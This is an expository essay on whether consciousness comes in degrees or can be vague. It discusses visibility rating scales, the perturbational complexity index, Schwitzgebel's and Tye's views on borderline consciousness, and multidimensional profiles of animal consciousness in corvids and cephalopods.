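Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, who object to the idea of degrees of consciousness, suggest that people who report a vague experience are only unsure what they saw. Overgaard and Sandberg reply that three of the scale's four points do not refer to certainty. However, three of the four do refer to it in the 2004 wording, which *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reprints. The lowest point mentions "mere guesses", the second-highest describes being almost certain of one's answer, and the highest describes having no doubt about it.

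A 2021 experiment gives Overgaard and Sandberg a better reply to the objection that clarity ratings measure only confidence. Participants rated either how clearly they had seen something or how confident they were in their answer, and the experimenters gave them false feedback. False feedback about clarity lowered both clarity ratings and accuracy, while false feedback about confidence did not lower accuracy. If clarity ratings measured only confidence, the two kinds of feedback should have had the same effect.

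The philosopher Matthias Michel argues that the scale measures the quality of what a person perceives, not how conscious she is of it. Someone can be fully aware of a figure on a distant hill while seeing too little to know who it is. Overgaard and Sandberg think that this criticism depends on a higher-order theory of consciousness, and that taking it seriously would mean discarding much of the research that relies on similar ratings. But Carruthers, who holds a global workspace theory instead, makes much the same point about shapes in the mist. A participant who reports a brief glimpse had an experience, however poor, and Windey and Cleeremans concede this when they remark that something "a little bit there" is still there.

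Overgaard and Sandberg put the burden of proof on their opponents, arguing that people know their own experiences best and describe them as gradual. However, the participants were describing how clearly they saw a triangle. Nobody asked them whether they had become more conscious, and they might well not have known how to answer.

### How scale and task can produce either result

Researchers who found all-or-none awareness tended to use long scales labelled only at the ends, while those who found gradual awareness tended to use short scales with a description at every point. The scale itself affects the ratings. Windey and Cleeremans found that a 21-point scale draws ratings towards its ends, although probably not enough to split a single broad cluster of ratings in two.

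A short scale can also make all-or-none awareness look gradual. In one of Windey and Cleeremans's experiments, participants saw coloured words and judged either the colour or whether the word named an animal or an object. They used every rating in both tasks, which suggested that awareness was gradual. But when Windey and Cleeremans compared the ratings with accuracy, accuracy rose steadily with the rating only in the colour task. In the word task, participants were at chance when they gave the lowest rating and about 90% correct when they gave either the middle or the highest. They seem to have either read the word or not, and used the middle rating for some other reason, perhaps because they had seen a few letters or felt they ought to use the whole scale.

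Windey and Cleeremans think the two camps disagree partly because they showed people different things. The brain processes what we see in stages, from simple features such as colour and orientation to letters, words and meanings. Windey and Cleeremans propose that awareness of simple features is gradual and awareness of words and numbers is all-or-none. For example, suppose the word BOW appears in red. Whether a viewer takes in 5%, 50% or 95% of it, she sees the same red, and more of it each time. But she can read the word only once she has taken in enough of all three letters, and then she becomes aware of the whole word.

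To test this, they and their colleagues kept the stimuli the same and changed only the task. When participants judged coloured numbers, accuracy and reported visibility rose more abruptly in the number task than in the colour task. One later experiment found more intermediate ratings in a low-level task, as predicted. The experiment with coloured words did not, and its support for the idea came from accuracy instead.

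This account explains a good deal, but it doesn't explain why masked words produced intermediate ratings in Sergent and Dehaene's own laboratory. Reading a word is clearly a high-level task. Windey and Cleeremans also point out that yellow shades into orange with no boundary, whereas no letter shades into another. This argument is weak because a person can see a yellowish orange perfectly clearly, so gradual differences between colours don't show that awareness of them is gradual.

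The proposal also leaves open whether awareness that seems gradual is made up of all-or-none steps. Sid Kouider and colleagues put forward the partial awareness hypothesis in 2010, which holds that a person gains access to each level of processing in an all-or-none way. Someone who half-sees a four-letter word might see two letters completely and the others not at all, and many small steps like this would look like a gradual change. Kim and Chong extended the idea to simple images in 2021. They found that as images became harder to see, people lost fine detail sooner than overall shape, and suggested that a vague experience might be full access to the coarse information without the fine detail.

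Overgaard and Sandberg doubt this. The brain processes coarse information quickly, so people should be quick to report a brief glimpse, yet they take longer to report unclear experiences than clear ones. They also cite an experiment in which participants saw eight objects at once and then had to choose which of two pictures or two words matched one of them. If a vague experience consisted of fragments, the fragments should have helped more with the pictures, since a few curves and edges match a drawing of a teapot better than they match the word "teapot". Participants did equally well with both. Overgaard and Sandberg do not regard the question as settled, and *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2025), a review of methods for measuring experience, still lists studies on both sides.

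### An index for whole-person states

In all these experiments the participants are awake, and only their awareness of one item changes. Doctors more often want to know whether a patient who does not respond is conscious at all. The perturbational complexity index, which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced, is the more manageable stand-in for phi. The patient does not have to see, hear or do anything. The procedure goes as follows:

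1. A coil next to the head delivers a magnetic pulse, which activates a patch of the cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response over roughly the next 300 milliseconds.
3. Researchers estimate which parts of the cortex produced the signals. A statistical test then marks each place at each moment with a 1 if it responded to the pulse and a 0 if it did not. The result is a large table of ones and zeros.
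4. A compression algorithm, much like those that shrink computer files, measures how much of the table is repetition.
5. Researchers divide the result by the value for a random table of the same size with the same share of ones.
6. They repeat the procedure at several places on the head and keep the highest score.

The algorithm in step 4 reads along the table and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The row 0001101001000 breaks into five pieces: 0, 001, 10, 100 and 1000. A row of the same length that simply alternates, 0101010101010, needs only three, because everything after the first two digits is repetition. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula for the final score. If the table has *L* entries and breaks into *c* pieces, then

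PCI = *c* ÷ (*L* × *H* / log₂ *L*)

where *H* is 1 if half the entries are ones and falls towards 0 as the table fills up with ones or with zeros. For example, a random table of 10,000 entries, half of them ones, would break into about 750 pieces. A brain response of the same size that broke into 300 would score 0.4.

A response that stays near the coil scores low because most of the table is zeros. A response that spreads across the cortex but is the same everywhere also scores low, because the table's rows repeat one another. A high score requires many parts of the cortex to respond, each in its own way. This is why the index appeals to people who think consciousness depends on integrated information.

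In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set a cut-off for an index of brain complexity using 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others were brain-injured but able to communicate. A cut-off of about 0.31 separated every conscious condition from every unconscious one. The researchers then tested patients who could not communicate. Of those in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness but not reliably, 94.7% scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no signs of awareness. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour.

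The scores vary continuously, but they may not measure amounts of consciousness, because a graded measurement can indicate something that has no degrees. A pregnancy test responds to a hormone whose concentration rises continuously, and the manufacturer sets a cut-off, yet a woman with twice as much of the hormone is not twice as pregnant. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* attributes to Casali and colleagues a range of 0.19 to 0.31 for vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for minimally conscious ones. The higher range for minimally conscious patients does not by itself show that consciousness comes in degrees. Casarotto and colleagues checked their scores only against yes-or-no facts about whether people were conscious, so, as with phi, their results give no reason to think that someone who scores 0.6 is more conscious than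 someone who scores 0.5.

The cut-off of 0.31 does not support an all-or-none view either. Researchers chose it because it sorted their cases best, and they could have found such a cut-off whether consciousness starts abruptly or increases gradually from zero.

### Reports, brain signals and experience

A report, a brain signal and an experience can each be gradual when the others are not. In the word task, people gave gradual ratings even though their reading seems to have been all-or-none. Noel and Faivre (2019) found a similar mismatch when they simulated how a brain combines sights and sounds. They built their networks on all-or-none principles, but the networks still gave intermediate reaction times under some conditions. Gradual changes in behaviour are therefore weak evidence that the underlying process is gradual.

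Brain signals don't remove the difficulty, because different signals in the same brain can show different patterns. In the 2005 recordings, the late waves that Dehaene takes as the sign of conscious perception were absent whenever participants rated a word at 10 or below on the 21-point scale. Yet participants gave different ratings within that range, and Overgaard and Sandberg point out that an earlier wave varied with those ratings. They ask how people could report these differences if they were conscious of nothing. *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* reports that both an early and a late signal varied with ratings on the four-point scale. Whether the brain's response looks gradual depends on which signal a researcher treats as the mark of consciousness, and researchers choose that signal largely by how well it fits people's reports.

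Comparisons between species are harder still. Animals cannot fill in a rating scale, and researchers who apply the complexity index to them sometimes have to change it. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes a version for animals that uses electrodes inside the brain and the firing of nerve cells, so its scores may not be comparable with human scores recorded from the scalp. The visual experiments have a more basic limit, because they measure awareness of a particular stimulus rather than how conscious someone is overall. A woman who rates a word as unseen still sees the screen and hears the room, and she may be as conscious as when she saw the word clearly. If we learned that a fish's awareness of a passing shadow fades in gradually, we still wouldn't know whether the fish was less conscious than she is.

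## Whether it can be indeterminate that a being is conscious

A fish might become aware of a shadow so gradually that, at some moment, there is no fact about whether it is aware of the shadow. There might also be no fact about whether the fish is conscious at all. Both claims are about vagueness, which is easier to understand in cases that don't involve minds, such as baldness.

A man with 100,000 hairs on his head is not bald, and pulling out a single hair never seems to turn a man who isn't bald into one who is. But if someone keeps pulling, the man eventually has no hair and is certainly bald. Along the way he seems to pass through a stage at which he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. We could then know exactly how many hairs he has and still not know whether to call him bald.

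Philosophers disagree about why this happens, and Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, describes four theories. The first is that speakers never decided exactly what "bald" means, the second is that its boundary shifts with context, and the third is that the world itself is indeterminate. The fourth is that one particular hair does make the difference but nobody can ever find out which, so nothing is ever truly indeterminate. Schwitzgebel asks supporters of this last theory to read him as claiming that "conscious" is like "green", whatever the truth about "green" may be, and unlike "exactly equal to four".

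Chin also points out that nobody expects research to discover how few hairs make a man bald, but many people expect science to discover whether octopuses are conscious. If octopuses are borderline cases, there may be no such fact to discover.

### Four possibilities

Schwitzgebel asks which things are conscious, from electrons and sponges through jellyfish, snails and frogs to apes. He argues that there are only four possible patterns:

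1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them. One species of toad might have just enough of what it takes, while a nearly identical species has slightly too little.
4. Some things are conscious, some are not, and some are borderline cases.

He rejects the first three options and concludes that there are borderline cases. The four options cover every possibility, so the strength of the argument depends on his reasons for rejecting the other three.

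Panpsychism is the view that everything is conscious. Most people find it incredible that an electron has experiences, but Schwitzgebel doesn't rely on this, because he thinks the truth about consciousness is bound to conflict with common sense somehow. He objects that panpsychists usually still face the same choice. If single electrons are conscious, we can ask whether pairs or larger groups of them are too. Three particles form seven groups (three singles, three pairs and one trio), and ten form 1,023. A panpsychist who counts every group as conscious, however scattered, has to accept that each particle in a person's body belongs to an unimaginable number of conscious beings. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some groups are conscious, but then they have to say whether the line between those groups and the others is sharp.

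Eliminativists hold that nothing is conscious, because the idea of consciousness contains false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial. Schwitzgebel replies that they still need a word for whatever natural property is present when people feel pain and absent from processes that we ordinarily call unconscious. He calls it "quasi-consciousness", and its boundary must be either sharp or vague. So eliminativists still face the question about boundaries, but they don't have to accept borderline experience, since they deny that there is any experience.

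### The case against a sharp line

Most scientific theories connect consciousness with something that varies in small steps. Some connect it with the sharing of information among systems in the brain, which can involve more systems or fewer. Others connect it with a certain kind of learning, such as the ability to associate two events separated by a gap in time, which can be longer or shorter. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think that any exact amount of sharing or length of gap divides conscious beings from the rest.

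A smooth scale can still have a sharp line across it, as age does at legal adulthood, but people chose that line. If there is a natural line between conscious beings and others, we would expect something to distinguish that point on the scale, such as a large, sudden change or some quantity first rising above zero.

Freezing is an example of many changes at once. Water cools without altering much and then turns to ice, which can bear the weight of a coin or bruise a toe. Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing takes time, so there are in-between states if we look closely enough. He also thinks that the evidence for a comparable change in consciousness is missing:

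- A great deal changes when a person wakes up, but sleepers dream, both in REM sleep and outside it, so waking is not where experience begins.
- Some people seem to be conscious under general anaesthesia, and different brain networks change at different times.
- There is no gap between animals with all the signs of consciousness and animals with none.
- Nobody has found a moment in the development of a fetus or an infant at which everything changes.

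Schwitzgebel argues that if the line between being conscious and not being conscious existed but made no visible difference to behaviour or the brain, consciousness would change dramatically across it while memory, attention and planning hardly changed. Consciousness would then be difficult to study, and it would be hard to see how it could affect what anyone does.

This part of his argument is less secure than it looks. His conclusion needs only one exception to the sudden onset of consciousness, so he can accept that it usually comes on suddenly, as Dehaene's experiments suggest. But his examples don't establish an exception. Behaviour and brain signals can change gradually even when the process behind them is all-or-none, so experience could end suddenly during a gradual descent into anaesthesia. A sharp beginning can also be unimportant at first and important later. The first drops from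 an overflowing bath make almost no difference to the room, but an hour later the ceiling below may have collapsed.

Perhaps consciousness also starts very small. Schwitzgebel compares this to having money. A person with one penny is hardly better off than someone with nothing, but she definitely has some money. Similarly, a sea anemone might have a little experience, such as a barely felt urge to pull away, while an adult human has far more. He objects that it is hard to say which animal would have only the minimum. A lizard seems an odd candidate, because lizards have complex vision, and if they are conscious at all, we would expect their visual experience to be about as complex. The same goes for ants and snails. The search for the minimum leads to something as simple as a thermostat, as it did for Chalmers in 1996, and attributing consciousness to thermostats is close to panpsychism.

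The step from complex vision to complex visual experience is the weakest in the argument. Schwitzgebel himself notes that people unconsciously process light on the retina into visible shapes. A lizard might process everything it sees unconsciously and experience nothing except an occasional faint discomfort. That would be surprising, but we know too little about lizards for our surprise to be strong evidence against it.

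Even so, a defender of the penny has to say what happens in the lizard's brain when the first speck of experience appears. Suppose the answer is that a first piece of information enters a global workspace. A workspace exists only if enough systems share information well enough, and "enough" is vague. The defender needs a quantity with a natural zero, such as phi in integrated information theory, which is either zero or greater than zero. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, an essay by Schwitzgebel, also treats this theory as an exception to his argument, because the theory's axioms, or starting assumptions, rule out borderline cases. But anyone who relies on the theory has to accept that some tiny feedback networks are conscious.

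Dualists could instead believe in a law of nature that produces experience once brain activity reaches an exact level. Such a law would be ugly but not absurd, since physicists already work with constants whose exact values nobody can explain. Schwitzgebel aims his argument at people who think that consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes and who reject both panpsychism and eliminativism. The argument is strong against them, mainly because they have no good reason to draw a sharp line in one place rather than another, but it is much weaker against dualists.

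### Evolution and the first experiences

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that experience evolved gradually, and Schwitzgebel cites his 2020 book *Metazoa* among the works that accept grey areas. Evolution involves a longer series of small steps than any human life does. A living person's ancestry runs back, parent by parent, to a creature with no nervous system. A sharp line would mean that somewhere in this series a parent had no experiences and its child did, although their bodies and behaviour were almost identical. That is about as hard to believe as the idea that one hair makes the difference between being bald and not.

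But gradual evolution doesn't guarantee borderline cases. A family could start with one penny and grow rich over ten generations, and there would still be a first member who had any money. Experience could also have started out tiny but definite, then grown. Evolution supports borderline cases only if the biological basis of experience has no sharp line between having none of it and having some. The argument about living animals depends on the same condition.

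If there were borderline creatures, some of their living relatives may be borderline too. Which ones depends on the theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel suggests that if consciousness requires an animal to represent its own mind in a sophisticated way, the borderline cases might include social mammals and birds. If it requires flexible learning of the kind found in bees, the borderline cases might be land snails and slugs. A human fetus might also pass through a borderline period, since a fertilised egg presumably isn't conscious and a newborn presumably is.

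### A workspace that is only partly global

We can more easily see what a borderline case might involve if we assume that a particular theory is true. Schwitzgebel's essay does this for artificial intelligence. In Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, ignition in the human brain is all-or-none, but engineers wouldn't have to build a machine that way. They could make information available to some processes and not others, or let it ignite only halfway.

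Suppose a delivery robot has five main processes: steering, route planning, memory, speech and goal-setting. A sensor detects that one of its wheels is overheating, but sends this information only to steering and route planning. The robot slows down and heads for the workshop. If someone asks whether anything is wrong, it says no, and the next day it has no record of the problem. If global workspace theory is true, is the robot conscious of the heat?

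A rule about how many of the five processes must receive the information would be hard to justify. If one is enough, a simple link from a sensor to a motor would produce experience, and the workspace would not be global. If all five are necessary, cutting the connection to speech would abolish an experience, yet people who lose the ability to speak still have experiences. Requiring three would be just as precise, but nobody could give a reason for choosing three over two or four.

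Suppose instead that all five processes receive the signal, but it is weak. It affects steering a little, leaves almost no trace in memory, and reaches speech only if someone asks the right question. A rule about how many processes must receive the information doesn't help here, because it is vague whether some of them have received it at all. In either version, the robot might be definitely conscious of other things, such as the road, so that only its awareness of the heat is borderline. If its whole workspace operates like this, it is indeterminate whether the robot is conscious at all.

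Human brains may make such cases rare. Schwitzgebel compares the brain to a basketball hoop, where it is seldom unclear whether the ball has gone through. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that information in the human brain could also be available to some processes and not others, and Schwitzgebel mentions some evidence for this. In certain visual illusions, people say that one object looks smaller than another of the same size, yet they open their fingers equally wide to pick up either. Supporters of Dehaene can reply that unconscious processes control the fingers, or that such cases are unusual.

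The robot example shows how global workspace theory could leave a question about consciousness without an answer, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. Someone who thinks experience is a further fact beyond the sharing of information will say that the robot either feels something or doesn't, and that its wiring only makes it hard to tell which.

### The intuition that experience is present or absent

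Many philosophers share that reaction. In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that it can be vague whether a being has any.

The philosopher Michael Antony had defended a similar view in 2006, and again in *Are Our Concepts conscious state and conscious creature Vague?* (2008). As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, a person who understands a vague concept must be able to imagine a series that runs from clear non-cases through borderline cases to clear cases. For baldness, she imagines men with less and less hair. Antony argues that nothing can vary in a series for consciousness as hair does in the series for baldness. A point of view can't fill this role, because anything that has one is already conscious. Physical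 structure can't fill it either, because our ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't specify which structures matter, or even whether consciousness is physical.

Simon thinks that Antony's argument has serious flaws and offers one of his own:

1. For every borderline case of a word, there is some description that would show a sufficiently competent speaker why the case is borderline. For example, a man who is five feet ten is borderline tall in a room of ordinary European men.
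2. Zombies are conceivable. (A zombie, in philosophy, is a being physically identical to a human but with no experience.)
3. So no physical description could show a competent speaker that a being is borderline conscious. However much it says about the brain, it could, as far as the speaker can tell from the meanings of the words, describe a being with no experience whatsoever.
4. Descriptions of experience don't help either. When a sound fades into silence, for instance, there could still be a precise moment at which the hearer's experience of it ends.
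5. So there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

If Simon or Antony is right, most physicalist theories face a serious problem. Take the theory that being conscious is the same as having a brain that broadcasts information widely enough. It is sometimes vague whether a brain does that. If it is never vague whether a being is conscious, the two can't be the same, since a being could be a borderline case of broadcasting widely enough without being a borderline case of consciousness. As Simon says, following Antony, such a theory could be approximately correct at best. A physicalist might replace "widely enough" with an exact number of neurons. But then she would have to explain why "conscious" refers to the property with exactly that number rather than to one with a slightly different number.

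The argument can also be reversed, so that a person who is confident that consciousness is a complicated brain process concludes that it must be vague. Antony recognises that many physicalists are committed to this. By contrast, Perkins, in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, argues that strong forms of dualism cannot allow for borderline consciousness. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that ordinary property dualists who think that vagueness comes from language must deny that it is ever vague whether a thing is conscious, which he takes to lead to panpsychism.

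### Imagining a borderline case from within

Schwitzgebel finds some appeal in the intuition that a being must be either conscious or not. We can imagine that a snail has some dim experience, or that it has none, but we can't imagine its being only sort of like something to be a snail. He argues that we fail because we have set ourselves an impossible task. To imagine a borderline state from within, we would have to imagine what it is like to be in it, but there is nothing that it is determinately like. Any experience we managed to imagine would be a definite one, and so not a borderline case. He compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only men who are definitely bald.

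He had made the same case in a blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), where he also used the example of imaginary numbers. A pupil who tries to picture 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of minus one, will fail. This shows that picturing sheep is the wrong test, not that the mathematics is incoherent.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects borderline cases because she can't imagine being in one. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's book on vague consciousness contains a related point that starts from Nagel. He wrote that we imagine an experience from within by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If we tried this with a borderline experience, our own state would presumably be borderline too, so we would have no clear example to consider.

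The philosopher Geoffrey Hall also criticised Antony and Simon in his 2022 paper "Is Consciousness Vague?". His argument depends on the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. Nobody can know something that isn't true, so a woman knows that she is conscious only if she is conscious. If it is indeterminate whether she is conscious, it can't be determinately true that she knows she is, or that she knows she is not. So even if people passed through a borderline state every night as they fell asleep, we should not expect anyone to have clear knowledge of it by introspection.

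Simon, however, asks for a description of any kind that would show why the state is borderline, not for us to imagine it from within. Against this, Schwitzgebel argues that our concept of consciousness may be a poor guide to difficult cases. People in 1500 could talk about gold and life without understanding either. They might have expected a range of metals between lead and gold, and a sharp line between living and non-living things, but the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse.

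In reply to the example of gold, Simon accepts that competent speakers can be mistaken about which cases are borderline, as they might be about a liquid that is three-quarters water and one-quarter something that looks like water. But he thinks that a speaker who understood perfectly how to use "water" could work out from the physical facts whether this liquid is a borderline case, and that even a perfect understanding of "conscious" would not be enough to do the same for consciousness. He also notes that he claims only that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible, so many of the usual replies to zombie arguments don't apply to his.

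His argument then depends mostly on its first premise, that competent speakers could in principle recognise every borderline case from some description. This is plausible for "tall", since we learn the word from people of all heights. But we learn to apply "conscious" to ourselves from clear cases such as pains and sights, and nobody has ever shown us a borderline example, so mastering the word might well not help us classify snails. Schwitzgebel's reply therefore shows that our failure to imagine or describe borderline cases is not a good reason to deny that they exist. It provides no evidence that they do exist, so he still needs the four-way argument to show that.

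A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog post raised a further difficulty. One definitely bald man can have slightly more hair than another and so be closer to the border, but it is hard to see how one definite experience could be closer to the border than another. Schwitzgebel later answered that not all vague categories work like baldness. Cars, bicycles and buses all seem equally clear examples of vehicles, yet it is unclear whether a piece of cardboard becomes a vehicle when someone slides down a hill on it. Alternatively, he says, less vivid or less widely broadcast experiences may be closer to the border. The first answer is safer because it doesn't require consciousness to come in degrees.

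### Tye's attempt to keep consciousness sharp

*Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), another of Schwitzgebel's posts, mentions that Tye earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague. In his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye treats the matter as a paradox. If consciousness is a physical process, it must have borderline cases, but he finds them inconceivable.

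According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye's solution is to distinguish two kinds of consciousness. The first, which he calls consciousness*, is a bare, contentless feeling. Every basic particle of matter has it, so no line separates particles that have it from particles that don't. The second is the richer consciousness of humans and other complex beings. It arises when consciousness* passes from the particles of a brain to a brain state that represents something and is "poised" to guide thought and action. Seeing red feels as it does partly because the brain state has consciousness* and partly because it represents red. Rocks and trees have no poised states, so they have no experience as wholes, although their particles are conscious*. Tye compares this to a play in which every act is elegant, but the whole may or may not be, depending on how the acts fit together.

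This solution requires Tye to accept a form of panpsychism and a new fundamental property of matter that physicists do not need. Schwitzgebel objects that his own view requires neither. He adds that Tye, by relying so heavily on what we can conceive, makes the arguments of Antony and Simon harder to resist.

Tye's theory is also doubtful as a solution to the paradox. He admits that it can be vague whether a brain state is poised. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why consciousness* should then pass to one borderline brain state and not to another that is almost the same. Tye rejects rival theories because they would have to draw an arbitrary line, but his own theory seems to need one too. Schwitzgebel understands him to allow that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, which would avoid the arbitrary line. But then only consciousness* is sharp, and the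 animal experiences that gave rise to the paradox are as vague as before.

The reviewer thinks Tye gave up too quickly on the simpler view that consciousness is vague, and compares consciousness to life. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be a borderline case of life, because they thought living things contained a vital force, which a thing either has or lacks. Biologists later gave up the idea of a vital force, and it now seems natural to call viruses borderline cases. Our conviction that consciousness has a sharp boundary might similarly be left over from dualism. Tye replies that if our concept of consciousness changed in this way, it would follow that there had never been any experiences, which is absurd. The reviewer answers that we would only be giving up the mistaken belief that experience involves something non-physical.

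The reviewer is right that a concept can lose its sharp boundary without its subject disappearing, since living things still existed after people stopped believing in the vital force. But the comparison is less helpful in deciding whether the concept of consciousness will lose its sharp boundary too. Once a biologist has explained how a virus copies itself and what it needs from its host, there seems to be nothing left to find out about whether it is alive. Dualists believe that after a similar explanation of a snail's nervous system, we could still ask whether the snail feels anything, and that the question would have a definite answer.

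## Kinds of consciousness and how different experiences can be compared

If a snail does feel something, its experience may differ from ours. Animals may differ in how their experience fits together, for example in whether they have one stream of experience or two. Researchers have drawn up profiles of several species to compare them on this. Particular experiences may also differ in character, for instance in how red looks. To compare character, researchers use another method, which they have tried mostly on human colour vision.

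### Five dimensions in place of one scale

Birch and colleagues draw on a debate in medicine. Doctors often place patients on a single scale from coma through sleep to full wakefulness, and critics object that this hides important differences between patients. Birch and colleagues expect animals to differ in even more ways than patients do, so they propose five dimensions of consciousness and list experiments relevant to each.

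Perceptual richness is the amount of detail in an animal's conscious perception. Researchers have to assess it separately for each sense, because an elephant probably has richer experiences of smell than a human but less detailed experiences of sight. They can measure how small a difference an animal detects by rewarding it for telling two patterns apart, then making the patterns more and more alike. But a camera can also tell patterns apart, so they need some sign that the animal's perception is conscious. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a puff of air hits the eye a second after a tone ends. People seem to learn this link only if they consciously notice the tone, the puff and the gap between them, so an animal's learning it is some evidence that the animal consciously hears the tone.

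Blindsight offers a more direct but invasive test. Monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex signal that nothing is there when something appears in the affected part of their view. But they can still use information about it when experimenters make them choose. This suggests that monkeys with undamaged brains see such things consciously.

An animal has high evaluative richness if its feelings of good and bad respond to many things at once and to small changes in them. In one experiment, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they put up with more cold for a sweeter drink. They seem to have weighed taste against temperature on a common scale. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs, but as of 2020, nobody had compared how finely different species make them.

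Unity is integration at a single time. Split-brain patients have had some or all of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, surgically cut. Such a patient may name only what appears on the right, while drawing with the left hand what appears on the left. Birds have no corpus callosum. To test for unity, researchers teach an animal a task using one eye and then test it with the other. Pigeons can transfer what they learn in the lower front part of each eye's view, which guides pecking, but almost none can do so for the upper and sideways part. Perhaps a pigeon has a single stream of experience that some information never reaches, since it would be odd for it to have one stream for the lower front part of its view and two for the upper and sideways part.

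Temporality is integration across time. Over short periods, human experience flows, and we see leaves blowing in the wind instead of inferring the motion from a series of snapshots. A visual illusion could show whether other animals' experience flows too. If two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people see a single dot that moves and changes colour on the way. Researchers could train an animal to respond differently to continuous and separate flashes, then see how it responds to the two dots. Over longer periods, temporality includes reliving the past and imagining the future, which researchers test by looking for memories of particular events and spontaneous planning.

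Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. In the mirror test, researchers mark an animal's body in a place it can see only in a mirror, then watch whether it tries to remove the mark. Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and magpies have reportedly passed, as has the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, though critics dispute the wrasse result. A harder test is whether an animal can use its own experience to work out what others experience. In one study, apes realised that others couldn't see through a barrier only if the apes had found it opaque themselves.

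### A crow and an octopus

Birch and colleagues sketch profiles for corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, and for cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The evidence looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | Corvids | Octopuses and their relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Colour vision that extends into the ultraviolet | No colour vision, but sensitivity to polarised light, and suckers that probably taste what they touch |
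| Evaluative richness | Some slide down snowy slopes again and again on a plastic lid; ravens turn pessimistic after watching another raven in a bad state | Octopuses play with floating bottles by squirting water at them; octopuses and squid have nerve cells that respond to injury |
| Unity | No corpus callosum; the two halves of the brain specialise in different tasks | An octopus's arms work partly independently of its brain; cuttlefish combine both eyes to judge depth |
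| Temporality | Scrub-jays remember what they hid, where and when, and store food in a room where they expect no breakfast | Cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and when, and eat less crab if they expect shrimp later |
| Selfhood | Magpies have reportedly passed the mirror test | No good evidence of self-recognition |

Corvids seem to be ahead on selfhood and perhaps on temporality. Birch and colleagues also conjecture that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds, and in birds than in cephalopods. But the octopus's profile is partly guesswork, since most of the evidence about memory and planning comes from cuttlefish. Birch and colleagues do not yet attach numbers to these comparisons.

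*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* concludes that corvids stand out in temporal richness even when compared with humans. If so, humans are not ahead of corvids on every dimension, so a cautious partial ordering cannot rank us above them. However, a jay's skill at finding food it has hidden doesn't show that it relives hiding it. Birch and colleagues suggest a better test. When people imagine walking across a room, the imagined walk takes about as long as a real one, so a similar match in timing would be evidence that an animal mentally rehearses what it is about to do.

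*Cephalopod Behavior*, a review, cites growing evidence that cephalopods feel pain and infers that they probably have good evaluative richness. This inference confuses having a feeling with having a wide range of feelings. An animal that could feel only one crude pain would experience negative valence but have almost minimal evaluative richness.

### Ten dimensions and two questions

In 2023 the philosophers Leonard Dung and Albert Newen proposed profiles of animal consciousness with ten dimensions, each tested by its own set of cognitive capacities. They begin with human consciousness, because we understand it best, and expect to revise the list as they learn more about animals. Newen says in an announcement from Ruhr University Bochum (2023) that comparing behaviour is the best available approach for now, because we know too little about how brains produce experience, even in humans, and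 the brains of the species in question are very different.

Dung and Newen also treat which animals are conscious and how their experiences differ as separate questions. They divide their tests into strong and weak indicators of consciousness. According to Technology Networks, they count an animal's memory of events in its own life, including when and where each event happened, as a strong indicator. Such memory is well documented in rats and some birds.

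On the earlier scheme, a species can have a detailed profile before anyone has shown that it is conscious. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* openly describes what crows' experience would be like if they had any. Dung and Newen use some of the same evidence to judge both whether a species is conscious and what its experience is like. For example, a jay's memory of where it hid a worm helps to show both that the jay is conscious and that its experience reaches beyond the present. If jays can have such memories without any experience, both conclusions lose their support.

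### Kinds of consciousness or kinds of mind

Dung and Newen's tests cover how an animal learns, reasons and forms abstract ideas, which are features of minds in general. A robot could weigh getting sugar against avoiding cold, or learn a task with one camera and perform it with another, without feeling anything. Two animals could reason very differently but have much the same experience. Profiles based on these tests might therefore describe different kinds of conscious mind rather than different kinds of consciousness.

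Perceptual richness is the clearest example. A short-sighted woman who puts on her glasses sees far more detail, but nobody would say she now has a different kind of consciousness. In Lee's comparison of an inner light and the room it illuminates, the glasses change only the room. Much the same is true of evaluative richness, and perhaps of selfhood, since an animal that becomes aware of itself is aware of one more thing. Higher-order theorists would disagree about selfhood, because they think consciousness requires a kind of self-awareness.

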